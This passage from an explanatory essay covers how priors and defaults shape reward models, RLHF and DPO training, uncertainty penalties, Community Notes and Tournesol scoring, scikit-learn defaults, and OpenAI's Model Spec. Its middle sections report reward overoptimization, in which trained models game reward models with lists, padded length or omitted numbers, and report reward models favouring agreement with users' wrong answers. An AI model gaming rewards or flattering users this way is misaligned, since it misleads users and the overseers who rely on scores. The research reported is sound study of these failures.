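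The reward models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. This test used only questions that the reward model got right on its own, and then had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen base, 8 billion parameters | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama base, 8 billion parameters | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen base, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% |
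| Allen Institute, Llama base, 8 billion parameters | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 63% |

The three Skywork models share a training method, so the differences between them come mainly from the base model. The two with a Llama base are the same size but have very different rates, which suggests that preference data and training matter at least as much as the base model.

Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged the features of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and removed the resulting direction from the features before the head computed a score. The same method also reduced length bias and a preference for certain positions in a list of options. Removing all three directions lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

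Removing the direction for agreement with the user didn't work, because it also made the reward models less likely to accept a user's correct suggestion. The features that signal agreement overlap with those that signal a good answer. The method also couldn't remove a weak tendency to reward the writing style of particular language models. Correcting these defaults would probably take new preference pairs in which the better answer disagrees with the user or comes in an unfamiliar style.

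## What guides a language model's answers where the reward is uncertain?

Developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started from, called the reference model. The reference model has usually already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples. Where the reward model scores several answers about equally, the penalty keeps the trained model's preferences among them close to the reference model's.

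### The best trade-off

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, let π(y) be that probability after training, and let r(y) be the reward. Training tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty.

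*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. The probabilities must add up to one, so at the optimum no small transfer of probability from one answer to another can help. The derivative must therefore be the same for every answer:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

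where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The odds of the second against the first start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by exp(lead/β), where the lead is the second answer's reward minus the first's. The second answer becomes more likely than the first only if its lead is more than β × ln 9, or about 2.2β. With β = 0.1, that is 0.22. The table shows how often the trained model gives the second answer.

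| Lead of the second answer | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 23% | 11% |
| 0.22 | over 99.9% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 94% | 15% |

If the two answers have equal rewards, the split stays at 90–10 for every β. No reward can produce an answer that the reference model would never give, because that answer's π₀ is zero.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this equivalence was already known in research on control. Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the KL penalty is needed. Without the penalty, even with a perfect reward model, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, including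 when others are almost as good.

### Evidence without a sample size

The formula for a shrunken star average includes n, the number of ratings, so the prior counts for more when there are few of them. But the formula for π(y) has no n, so a reward counts in full whether it rests on thousands of similar comparisons or is just what the network happens to produce on an unusual prompt.

Suppose the two answers are equally good, but on an unfamiliar prompt the reward model scores the second 0.3 higher by accident. At β = 0.1, this error multiplies the second answer's odds by 20, and the trained model gives that answer 69% of the time. At β = 0.05, the odds are multiplied by 403, and the model gives it 98% of the time. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the damage from reward errors grows exponentially with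 the size of the error and with 1/β.

A larger β limits this damage, but it also holds the model back on prompts where the reward is reliable.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Putting this reward into the usual loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ gives

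−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

Minimizing this trains the language model directly on people's preferences. Before training, π equals π₀, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero.

Suppose many people compare the two answers from the example, and 75% prefer the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second answer's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. For these same judgments, the best fit gives the second answer odds of 3^(1/β) to 9, so the result depends on β. At β = 1 the odds are 1 to 3, and the language model gives the more popular answer only a quarter of the time. At β = 0.5 the odds are even, and at β = 0.1 they are 6,561 to 1.

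If only one person has compared each pair, which is common, β no longer limits how extreme the odds can become. As with a new item that has won its only comparison, no finite odds are best. In practice, training ends before the odds become extreme. Training on each pair also limits the odds for the others, because all the pairs change the same network.

The loss has no term for prompts outside the training data, so the model answers them as the reference model would, except where training on other prompts has changed its behavior.

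Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the compared answers as the reference. When that model isn't available, they train a substitute to imitate the preferred answers, so those answers count twice, in the prior and in the evidence.

### How close training gets to the formula

The formula describes an ideal that training may not reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each distance from the reference model and compared it with the rewards real methods achieved when summarizing Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Direct preference optimization and two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short at every distance. Picking the best of many answers from the reference model came close to that maximum, but at the largest distances it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

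How strongly the prior influences a model's answers can also depend largely on when training stops. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance.

A weak penalty can also fail to preserve the reference model's variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid. In theory, a small β should make the model give all the valid answers in their original proportions. But a network can learn to repeat one valid answer much more easily than to avoid every invalid one. With β = 0.01, a gain of one percentage point in how often answers are valid offsets one more unit of divergence, so training tends to collapse onto a few answers.

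### Lowering the reward where models disagree

Many researchers have tried to supply the missing measure of reliability. The oldest method discussed here is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose three models score two answers as follows.

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
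| Familiar answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar answer | 0.0, 1.2, 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.22 |

The mean and the median favour the unfamiliar answer, while the other two rules favour the familiar one. Those two rules are pessimistic in the same way as ranking products by a lower confidence bound.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested all four rules with ensembles of five reward models. The choice of rule made little difference, and the plain mean usually ranked at or near the top. This suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging out errors rather than from pessimism. When they used their largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.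 The judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can reveal only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each reward model's error combines a shared part of 0.3 with an individual part that has a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging five models cuts the individual part to about 0.27, and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.06. The shared 0.3 remains, and at β = 0.1 it still multiplies an answer's odds by 20. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that as an ensemble grows, the trained language model approaches the one that the average reward model would produce, including any bias the ensemble's members share.

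Ensemble members built on the same pretrained model are especially likely to share errors. They start with the same features, so if those features place a long, evasive answer close to a thorough one, every member will tend to overrate the evasive answer, and their close agreement will look like certainty.

Separate pretraining reduces this problem, but the ensemble's members still learn from similar text and the same preference pairs. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After the language model was trained against an ensemble with separate pretraining, roughly half of its answers were lists. In another experiment, summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. In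 each case, all members of the ensemble gave these outputs high scores.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Another approach asks how much an answer resembles those in the training data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate this from the features in a single reward model's last layer. If e is the list of features for an answer, its uncertainty is

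U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over every answer in the training data, I is the identity matrix, and b and λ are positive numbers. If there is only one feature, and it equals 1 for all n training answers and for a new answer, then the new answer has U = b/√(n + λ). The formula now includes the missing sample size n, and λ acts as a number of imaginary observations added to it.

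Suppose there are two features, clarity and rhyme, the data contain 99 clear answers that don't rhyme, and λ = 1. Another clear answer that doesn't rhyme has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while an answer that only rhymes has an uncertainty of b.

However, the measure M is limited because it counts the features of individual answers rather than the differences between paired ones. If both answers in every training pair rhymed, the formula would classify rhyme as familiar, even though no comparison had tested whether people like it.

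Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty measure by using a large reward model in place of human preferences and training a smaller one on its choices. Uncertainty rose as the smaller model's scores diverged from the larger one's. An ensemble of three models with a similar total size tracked this divergence less well, particularly on summaries.

They then used the measure in two ways. The simple way subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward. This can be too pessimistic because it assumes the worst about each answer separately. If nobody knows whether length is good or bad, it may penalize long answers for being long and short answers for being short. Their preferred method, AdvPO, looks for the single plausible set of reward weights that is worst for the language model's answers overall, compared with a set of acceptable sample answers. People and GPT-4 together judged the results.

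| Comparison | Dialogue, win–lose | Summaries, win–lose |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer against no penalty | 33.5%–27% | 50%–30% |
| AdvPO against no penalty | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| AdvPO against no penalty with the same sample answers | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
| AdvPO against penalty on each answer | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |

The third row is the fairest test of the uncertainty measure, because both sides use the sample answers. On summaries, the advantage in this row is much smaller than in the second.

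### Rewards with a margin of error

A reward model can also learn its own margin of error. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, introduced PURM, which gives each answer a bell curve of possible rewards with mean m and standard deviation s. It learns both from ordinary preference pairs. PURM measures how much two answers' curves overlap as

√(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²)))

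An answer's uncertainty u is its average overlap with many other answers. Its reward in training is m − λu, and Sun and colleagues set λ to 10.

Suppose all other answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new answer with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 has an overlap of 0.14, and its reward falls to 2.6. If its standard deviation is 3, the overlap is 0.52 and the reward falls to −1.2. But overlap also depends on the mean. An ordinary answer, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, overlaps completely with the others and loses 10 points. An answer that is mistakenly given an extremely high mean and a small standard deviation therefore gets only a small penalty.

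Sun and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with those of GPT-4o. Before training, their model won 14.6% of the comparisons.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Minimum of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

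PURM's uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while the ensemble's hardly varied. This is good evidence that PURM can detect unfamiliar material. The improvement in answers is less certain, because it was measured on one small language model by an AI judge.

The penalty's strength, λ, also needs tuning. With λ = 0, the results were about the same as with a standard reward model, and with λ = 50, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy.

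### When rewards are too optimistic

The case for pessimism is stronger when errors are mostly in the same direction. A process reward model scores each step of a solution by estimating the chance that the solution will end correctly. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate ordinary prediction error in these scores from error caused by a mismatch between models. The mismatch arises because the training data record how often one language model finished solutions correctly, while a different and often weaker model uses the scores.

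For example, a strong model might finish a half-written solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time. If the process reward model predicts 85%, it overestimates the strong model by 5 percentage points and the weak one by 35. When Qiao and colleagues tested this with a small language model on visual mathematics problems, the reward model's scores were too high on average, especially on a benchmark unlike the training data.

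Their remedy starts with an ensemble, in which a small network gives more weight to the members likely to be reliable for the step in question. The method then multiplies each member's weight by exp(−score/β₂), where a smaller β₂ means more caution, and rescales the weights. This is the formula for the penalized optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. If three equally weighted members give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and β₂ = 0.3, the combined score falls from 0.60 to 0.43. If all three give 0.9, it stays at 0.9.

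That is the shared-error problem again, and here the members share a single underlying language model. Qiao and colleagues add a different fixed random network to each member to keep their scores from becoming too similar.

On four benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and actual success fell from 25.7 to 18.6 percentage points. The answers improved only slightly. Choosing the best of 16 answers with the new scores gave an average accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for a standard process reward model, 54.3% for a majority vote among the 16, and 51.8% for a single answer. Leaving out the shift towards lower scores lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points per benchmark.

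### What caution falls back on

Lowering an uncertain reward moves a language model's answers back toward the reference model's, which aren't neutral. In the 90–10 example with β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.5 makes the second answer appear 94% of the time. If an uncertainty penalty takes 0.4 off that lead, the share falls to 23%. The first answer is then more common because the reference model gave it a higher probability, even though no person has judged it to be better.

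Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias, harmfulness and dishonesty among the undesirable features that language models pick up from their training text. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. If the language model gives the misconception a 90% probability and the reward model has had little feedback on answers like the correction, a penalty on uncertainty lowers the correction's score and so favors the misconception.

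A reasonable argument for falling back on the reference model is that its answers are usually fluent and relevant. Rafailov and colleagues also note that staying close to it keeps the language model where the reward model is accurate. But the reward model is accurate there only if people judged answers like the reference model's, and Eisenstein and colleagues observe that the answers people compared generally come from some other model.

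The answer also depends on the reference model when a reward model only chooses among finished answers. If the reference model gives the right answer 1% of the time, a set of 16 candidates contains it only about 15% of the time, so even a perfect reward model usually can't choose it.

### Keeping several possible rewards

Pessimism can discard useful information. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. One gives 1 to answer A and 0 to everything else, and the other does the same for answer B. The minimum reward is 0 for both answers, and so is the mean minus the standard deviation. A and B therefore score the same as a useless answer, and any preference among the three comes from the reference model.

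*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents ROSA, a method that trains a language model with several possible reward functions. ROSA draws n answers from the model, finds the best one according to each function, and maximizes the average of those best scores. If one function favors answer A and another favors B, a set containing both does well whichever function is right. When each function rewards a different single answer and all the functions are equally likely, the best strategy for any n of at least 2 is to give those answers equally often, regardless of how often the reference model gave each one.

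When the functions are not equally likely, the split depends on n. If A's function is 70% likely and B's is 30% likely, the model should give A 70% of the time with n = 2 and about 55% of the time with n = 5. A model that maximized the average reward would always give A.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer. The language model wasn't given information about which judges were correct. In all three cases, ROSA performed better than training on the average reward or on either pessimistic score. It also did better on problems from a different competition, scored by whether at least one of several attempts was correct.

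That measure suits ROSA, which aims for a good set of answers, but someone who sees only one answer may do worse with ROSA. In the 70–30 example with n = 2, a single answer from ROSA satisfies the true reward function 58% of the time, while always giving A would satisfy it 70% of the time. ROSA makes more sense when a user can choose among several answers or a program can check them.

ROSA also needs a prior of its own, because somebody has to choose the reward functions and their probabilities. If none of those functions rewards the right answer, nothing in the method favors including that answer in the set.

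## Who chose these defaults?

Anyone who trains a language model with ROSA has to choose the reward functions and could be asked to explain them. Most of the defaults in earlier sections also came from someone's decision, but that person may have had another purpose or left no explanation. Two teams did record their reasons.

### Reasons on record

In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues at Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, explained why they penalized a note's helpfulness score much more than its viewpoint. They wanted few bad notes to reach the public because of the "risks to our community and reputation".

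That explains why the penalty is heavy, but not why it is 0.15 instead of 0.10 or 0.20. The team had better evidence for its choice of model. It scored a sample of notes with several algorithms, surveyed more than 7,000 Twitter users, and kept the algorithm that did best at informing readers and winning broad approval.

Jay Baxter, one of the designers, said in an interview that different regularization might have produced a different pattern of scores (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, 2024, *The Making of Community Notes*). Keith Coleman, who leads the project, said that whether a note appears is "up to the people, not a company". X has no button for promoting or demoting a single note, and the team says it has never changed an individual note's status. This limits the company's power, but the raters didn't choose the regularization penalty, which often decides the outcome for a note with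 few ratings.

Tournesol's developers gave reasons for individual numbers. In *Solidago*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) tried several values of each setting on the platform's data and looked at how the scores spread out. They gave the Gaussian prior on each person's scores a weight of 0.02 because at 0.2 a video needed many comparisons to get a very high or low score, and at 0.002 they worried that one comparison might be enough.

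They chose L, the most that one rater can move a video's score, in the same way. They feared that L = 0.05 would keep all but the most widely rated videos close to zero. With L = 0.2, just three raters could lift a video above 40 on a displayed scale that ends at 100. Tournesol doesn't recommend videos that score below 20. With L = 0.1, two raters can lift a video to 19.6 at most, so a video needs at least three raters to be recommended. By the same formula, it would need at least five with L = 0.05 and two with L = 0.2.

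Hoang and colleagues give two reasons for setting zero so that 15% of scores fall below it. First, they believe that 15% of rated videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video. They also say the setting puts most people's scores around 50, leaves room above them for the best videos, and creates a clear gap between rated and unrated videos, which they call a "presumption of non-recommendability". Volunteers could test the belief by comparing rated videos with random ones. If the true share were 5%, the first reason would no longer support the setting, but the second still might.

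### A default that comes with the software

Many people never choose a penalty, because their software applies one by default. Scikit-learn, a free machine learning library for Python, has a function called *LogisticRegression* that fits logistic regression models, which predict yes-or-no outcomes. According to its documentation, the function applies a penalty with C = 1.0 by default. A smaller C means a stronger penalty, and C = 1 is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1 on each coefficient.

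The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so people can fit it with this function. If they keep the default C, they get the penalty weight a = 1 from the section on pairwise comparisons. With that weight, a newcomer needed 22 straight wins to take the lead.

The library's developers, Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues (2013), say in *API design for machine learning software* that each default should give a sensible baseline and work well for non-experts in many common situations. This is a good reason to supply a number, but it doesn't favour 1.0 over 0.5 or 2. Their logistic regression example sets the type of penalty and leaves its strength at the default.

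Some scikit-learn users wanted no penalty. In *Suggestion*, a thread on the library's development site, one user asked for an unpenalized version because the best-fitting coefficients are sometimes of interest in themselves. A developer replied that the penalty always makes fitting faster and that statistical analysis was not really the library's focus. Another user said the default was so surprising that the manual should state it in bold. By June 2019, the library had an option to turn the penalty off, as Mueller (2019) told a puzzled user in the mailing-list reply *LogisticRegression*.

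The default strength has been harder to change. Livezey (2019), in *Difference in normalization between Lasso and LogisticRegression + L1*, pointed out that the penalty's strength depends on the number of data points, unlike in another of the library's models. Someone replied that changing this default would be dangerous, presumably because existing programs would give different results.

Two statisticians debated how strong such a default should be. Gelman (2019), in *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn*, defended a prior with a variance of 1, provided that users first put their variables on a common scale. He argued that very weak priors give noisy estimates and may lead people to leave out useful variables.

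Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist, preferred a default prior worth about two observations. By the earlier conversion, C = 1 is worth about four comparisons. In a study of a drug, a strong penalty can shrink the estimated effect of age towards zero, so that the drug's estimated effect includes some of the effect of age. Greenland accepted a prior that pulls estimates into the range debated by people with a stake in the result. A stronger prior would favour some of those people over others, and users would defend their results by saying that they had followed an accepted default.

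Gelman and Greenland agreed that some penalty is better than none. Gelman's concern about noise matters a great deal for ranking new items, because without a penalty a single win can give an item an infinite score. But Greenland is right that popularity doesn't justify a default. One commenter wanted the software to stop with an error until the user supplied a prior, just as a fluid simulator shouldn't guess a fluid's density. That would make users responsible for the prior, though many would probably copy it from a tutorial.

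### Who could justify a default?

Defaults arise by at least four routes, and the person to ask is different for each.

| Route | Example | Who could be asked to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate choice | Birdwatch's heavy penalty | The designers |
| Tuning for predictive accuracy | The film penalty with the lowest prediction error | Whoever chose the test data and the measure of error |
| Estimation from past raters | A prior mean taken from an archive | Whoever decided which past items were comparable |
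| Inheritance | C = 1.0, or a base model's preference for "Freedom" | Whoever kept it |

Even with tuning, somebody has to choose what counts as an error. A commenter on Gelman's post gives the example of predicting tides. A low average error is good enough for drawing a coastline on a map, but the owner of a beach house needs to know whether the water will reach the living room. Similarly, a penalty tuned on an archive full of popular films may suit those films better than obscure ones.

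When a default comes from past ratings, the raters supplied the data, but someone else decided to apply their average to a new kind of item, and only that person can defend the decision. The neutral point in Community Notes also depends on past raters who didn't choose it.

Inherited defaults are the hardest to account for. Scikit-learn's developers can defend C = 1.0 as a general starting point, but they know nothing about the items others will rank with it. The developers of a base model probably never intended its preference for "Freedom", but the team that builds a reward model on it can at least say whether they tried another base model.

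A default can also come about in more than one way. Birdwatch's designers set the penalty at 0.15, but its present strength depends partly on how active the raters are, and perhaps nobody decided it should be this strong.

### Written defaults for language models

Developers of language models can also state defaults in words. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, contains some rules that users can't override and a larger set of defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference.

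In one example in the Spec, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan without first saying that the business needs an ethical justification. This guidance applies even if no contractor ever compared two answers about tobacco companies, so it can cover cases that human feedback missed. People can also read it and object to it, which they can't do with a random initial weight.

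OpenAI is also clearly the organization to ask. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback.

The 29 October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec gives unfamiliar cases more attention. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI bases the guidance on five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. The aim is for models to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. The revision also drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds defaults on human agency and social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

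Broad values apply to more situations than detailed rules, but they make it harder to predict what a model should do in any one situation. Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so those examples don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

The Spec's effect on training is only partly known. OpenAI trains models to follow it, tests whether they do, and reports that newer models comply better. But it says they still fall short because training can lag behind the document and can't cover every situation. Another reason it gives is that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently on a new kind of prompt. After the October revision, OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the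 new version and that it was exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI would defend, but weaker evidence of how a model will answer an out-of-distribution prompt. Even when an answer follows the Spec, an outsider can't easily tell whether the document, the preference data or the base model caused it.

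### Is it neutral to withhold a verdict?

When X doesn't show a note, it may seem to be declining to judge. The costs suggest otherwise. Let p be the probability that a note is good, W the cost of publishing a bad note, and O the cost of withholding a good one. Publishing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and withholding has an expected cost of p × O. Publishing is therefore better when

p > W / (W + O)

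If publishing a bad note is as harmful as withholding a good one, X should publish any note that is more likely than not to be good. If publishing a bad note is four times as harmful, the note should be at least 80% likely to be good. Withholding every uncertain note would make sense only if withholding a good note did almost no harm.

Wojcik and colleagues' own data show that O can be substantial. In the summer of 2022, Twitter showed notes on posts to a random group of US users and compared them with a control group. Over one two-week period, people who could see the notes liked the posts 11.9 times per 1,000 views and retweeted them 3.0 times, compared with 17.6 and 4.2 in the control group. At those rates, withholding a good note from a misleading post with a million views leads to about 5,700 extra likes and 1,200 extra retweets. Wojcik and colleagues think the true effect is larger,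 because they couldn't identify exactly who had seen a note.

Delays also let more people see a post before its note appears. Coleman recalled that notes took a median of about five hours to appear in the first days of the Israel–Hamas war. The interviewer cited research in which the typical post got half its views within 79 minutes. If the remaining views keep halving at that rate, only 7% are still to come after five hours. Baxter objected that posts popular enough to get notes keep drawing views for many times longer. With a half-life of eight hours, for example, 65% of views would still be to come.

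Publishing a mistaken note also does harm, since a mistaken note on an accurate post would probably discourage people from sharing it. Some mistaken notes get high scores. For a survey in April 2022, the Birdwatch team considered notes with a score of at least 0.3. Of the 49 that passed its other checks, it removed three because they contained factual errors on matters of broad public interest, though some of the 49 scored below the 0.40 needed for publication.

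Coleman adds that even a correct note may reduce readers' trust in the whole system if they find it biased. This is a good reason to withhold a note that one side has already rejected, but a weaker reason to withhold one that hardly anyone has rated, since nobody yet knows how readers would react to it.

Laprevotte's test of a weaker penalty gives a rough idea of what X's setting implies. In that test, 81.3% of the sampled ratings were "helpful". If each additional note had the same chance of being good, withholding them all would make sense only if publishing a bad note did more than 4.3 times as much harm as omitting a good one. The true ratio could be quite different, because the 81.3% is a share of ratings, not notes. A ratio of four or five is defensible, but choosing it requires a judgment about whose losses matter more.

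Early mistakes are also easier to correct when they make a note public than when they hide one, because many more people see a public note and can rate it down. Laprevotte found that hidden notes often get no further ratings from established raters.

### Who should make the choice?

Designers understand what the settings do, whereas few users could say how a penalty of 0.15 differs from one of 0.05. The Birdwatch team could also run surveys and simulate attacks. But designers have their own interests. A bad note embarrasses the company, and readers rarely notice when a good one is missing, so a team that considers its own reputation may set W too high.

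The people affected by a default have a strong claim to choose it, because weighing two kinds of harm isn't a technical question. OpenAI similarly argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, although its own staff approve the Spec. Users have already influenced some defaults. Tournesol gives untrusted accounts some voting rights because its users demanded it. X has accepted scoring code from outsiders, and Baxter would eventually like the public to write the algorithm.

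It is hard to decide who counts as the community, and combining their views requires another aggregator with its own defaults. The most active users may not be typical, and Hoang and colleagues suspect large biases among Tournesol's contributors. Readers who never saw a withheld note are also unlikely to vote for a lower threshold.

A third option is to fix a rule before the items arrive, so that nobody can adjust it to help or hurt a particular one. In keeping with this principle, X's team says it would sooner take down the whole system than a single note. OpenAI argues that published rules make any change explicit. However, somebody still has to write the rule, and its effects can change while its text stays the same, as the growth of X's penalty shows. A rule can also be hard to revise once many people depend on it, as happened with scikit-learn's default.

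These options can work together. For Community Notes, a representative group of users could decide how much worse it is to wrongly publish a note than to wrongly withhold one. Designers could turn that ratio into a penalty and a threshold, and make both public before applying them to new notes. This would be much harder for a reward model, because nobody knows how to turn such a ratio into a choice of base model.

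## How can a default be audited?

A designer can give good reasons for a penalty without knowing how many verdicts depend on it. Anyone with the ratings and the formula can count those verdicts, and a spreadsheet is enough for a small collection.

### Count the verdicts that flip

In a weighted average, the prior's share of a score is k/(n + k), where n is the number of ratings and k is the prior weight. After ten ratings with k = 5, for example, a third of the score comes from the prior. A large share means that the prior may have decided the verdict. To check, an auditor recalculates every score under each prior that someone could reasonably defend and counts the verdicts that change.

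Suppose a video site uses a prior mean of three stars and k = 5, and recommends videos that score at least 3.5. The auditor would accept any prior mean from 3.0 to 3.4 and any k from 2 to 10. A video's lowest and highest scores always occur when the prior mean and k are each at one end of their range, so four calculations per video are enough to find them.

| Video | Ratings | Average | Prior's share | Current score | Range of scores | Verdict flips |
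|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.00 | 83% | 3.33 | 3.18–3.93 | yes |
| B | 3 | 2.00 | 63% | 2.63 | 2.40–3.08 | no |
| C | 4 | 4.00 | 56% | 3.44 | 3.29–3.80 | yes |
| D | 8 | 3.88 | 38% | 3.54 | 3.39–3.78 | yes |
| E | 20 | 3.80 | 20% | 3.64 | 3.53–3.76 | no |
| F | 100 | 3.52 | 5% | 3.495 | 3.47–3.52 | yes |

Four of the six verdicts are prior-decided. The prior makes up most of B's score, but no prior in the range would get B recommended. It makes up only 5% of F's score but still decides the verdict, because F's average is so close to the threshold. Changing one setting at a time can miss prior-decided verdicts. If k stays at 5, D is recommended at every prior mean in the range, and it loses the recommendation only when k is larger.

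An auditor can get almost any count by widening or narrowing the range, so the auditor should fix the range before anyone sees the results. The method also misses any default that the auditor didn't think to vary.

On a real system, finding k may be the hardest step. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty in Community Notes is worth 8.97 ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos use the same setting of 0.15 but add up the squared errors instead of averaging them, which they say matches X's code, so the penalty would be worth only 0.15 of a rating. For a note with ten ratings, the prior's share is 47% if k is 8.97 and 1.5% if k is 0.15. X's team puts the effective minimum at ten ratings, which fits 8.97 much better than 0.15.

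An auditor can settle the question by calculating k from the code's output. At the best fit, the prediction errors on a note's ratings add up to k times the note's score, because the slope of the squared error has to cancel the slope of the penalty. Suppose a note has a score of 0.316 and ten ratings, whose residuals average 0.6 before the score is subtracted. The errors then add up to 10 × (0.6 − 0.316) = 2.84, and dividing by 0.316 gives a k of about 9. The calculation is exact only if the code gives every rating equal weight.

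In a sensitivity analysis of the rebuilt Community Notes model, Laprevotte lowered the penalty to as low as 0.005 and, separately, the threshold to as low as 0.20. When these looser versions added as many notes as the precedent rule did, only about half of the added notes were the same. An audit should therefore compare individual verdicts as well as totals.

### Add extreme imaginary ratings

An auditor can also check how far one more rating could move a score. According to *Community Notes by X*, an online explainer, X does this by fitting the model several times with extra extreme ratings from imaginary "pseudo-raters." The results give a lower and an upper bound on each note's score.

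In a weighted average, a new rating r moves the score by (r − score)/(n + k + 1). One star would lower video C from 3.44 to 3.20, and five stars would raise it to 3.60, so one person's rating could change whether it is recommended. Any new rating would leave video E between 3.54 and 3.69, and it would still be recommended. In Community Notes, the auditor must also give the imaginary rater a leniency and a viewpoint, and should try both ends of each scale.

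This test finds verdicts that one person could overturn, but a strong prior can make a poorly supported score look certain. With k = 50, video C, which has just four ratings, would score 3.07, and one more could move it no further than 3.04 or 3.11. The bounds are therefore useful only alongside the number of ratings and the prior's share.

The auditor may also want to add five or ten imaginary ratings, since adding only one shows little about the effect of organized groups. Even one can be a demanding test. Laprevotte's precedent rule requires a note to survive one extra opposing rating of the maximum size, and 53.3% of the notes that reached this test failed it.

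### Hide most of the ratings

An auditor can test a default on items that already have hundreds of ratings. The auditor hides all but five of an item's ratings, scores it again, and compares the result with its long-run average. Repeating this for many items shows whether the default treats some groups worse than others.

The invented site has four cooking videos and four repair videos, each with hundreds of ratings. With five ratings and k = 5, each new score is halfway between the prior mean of three and the average of the five ratings.

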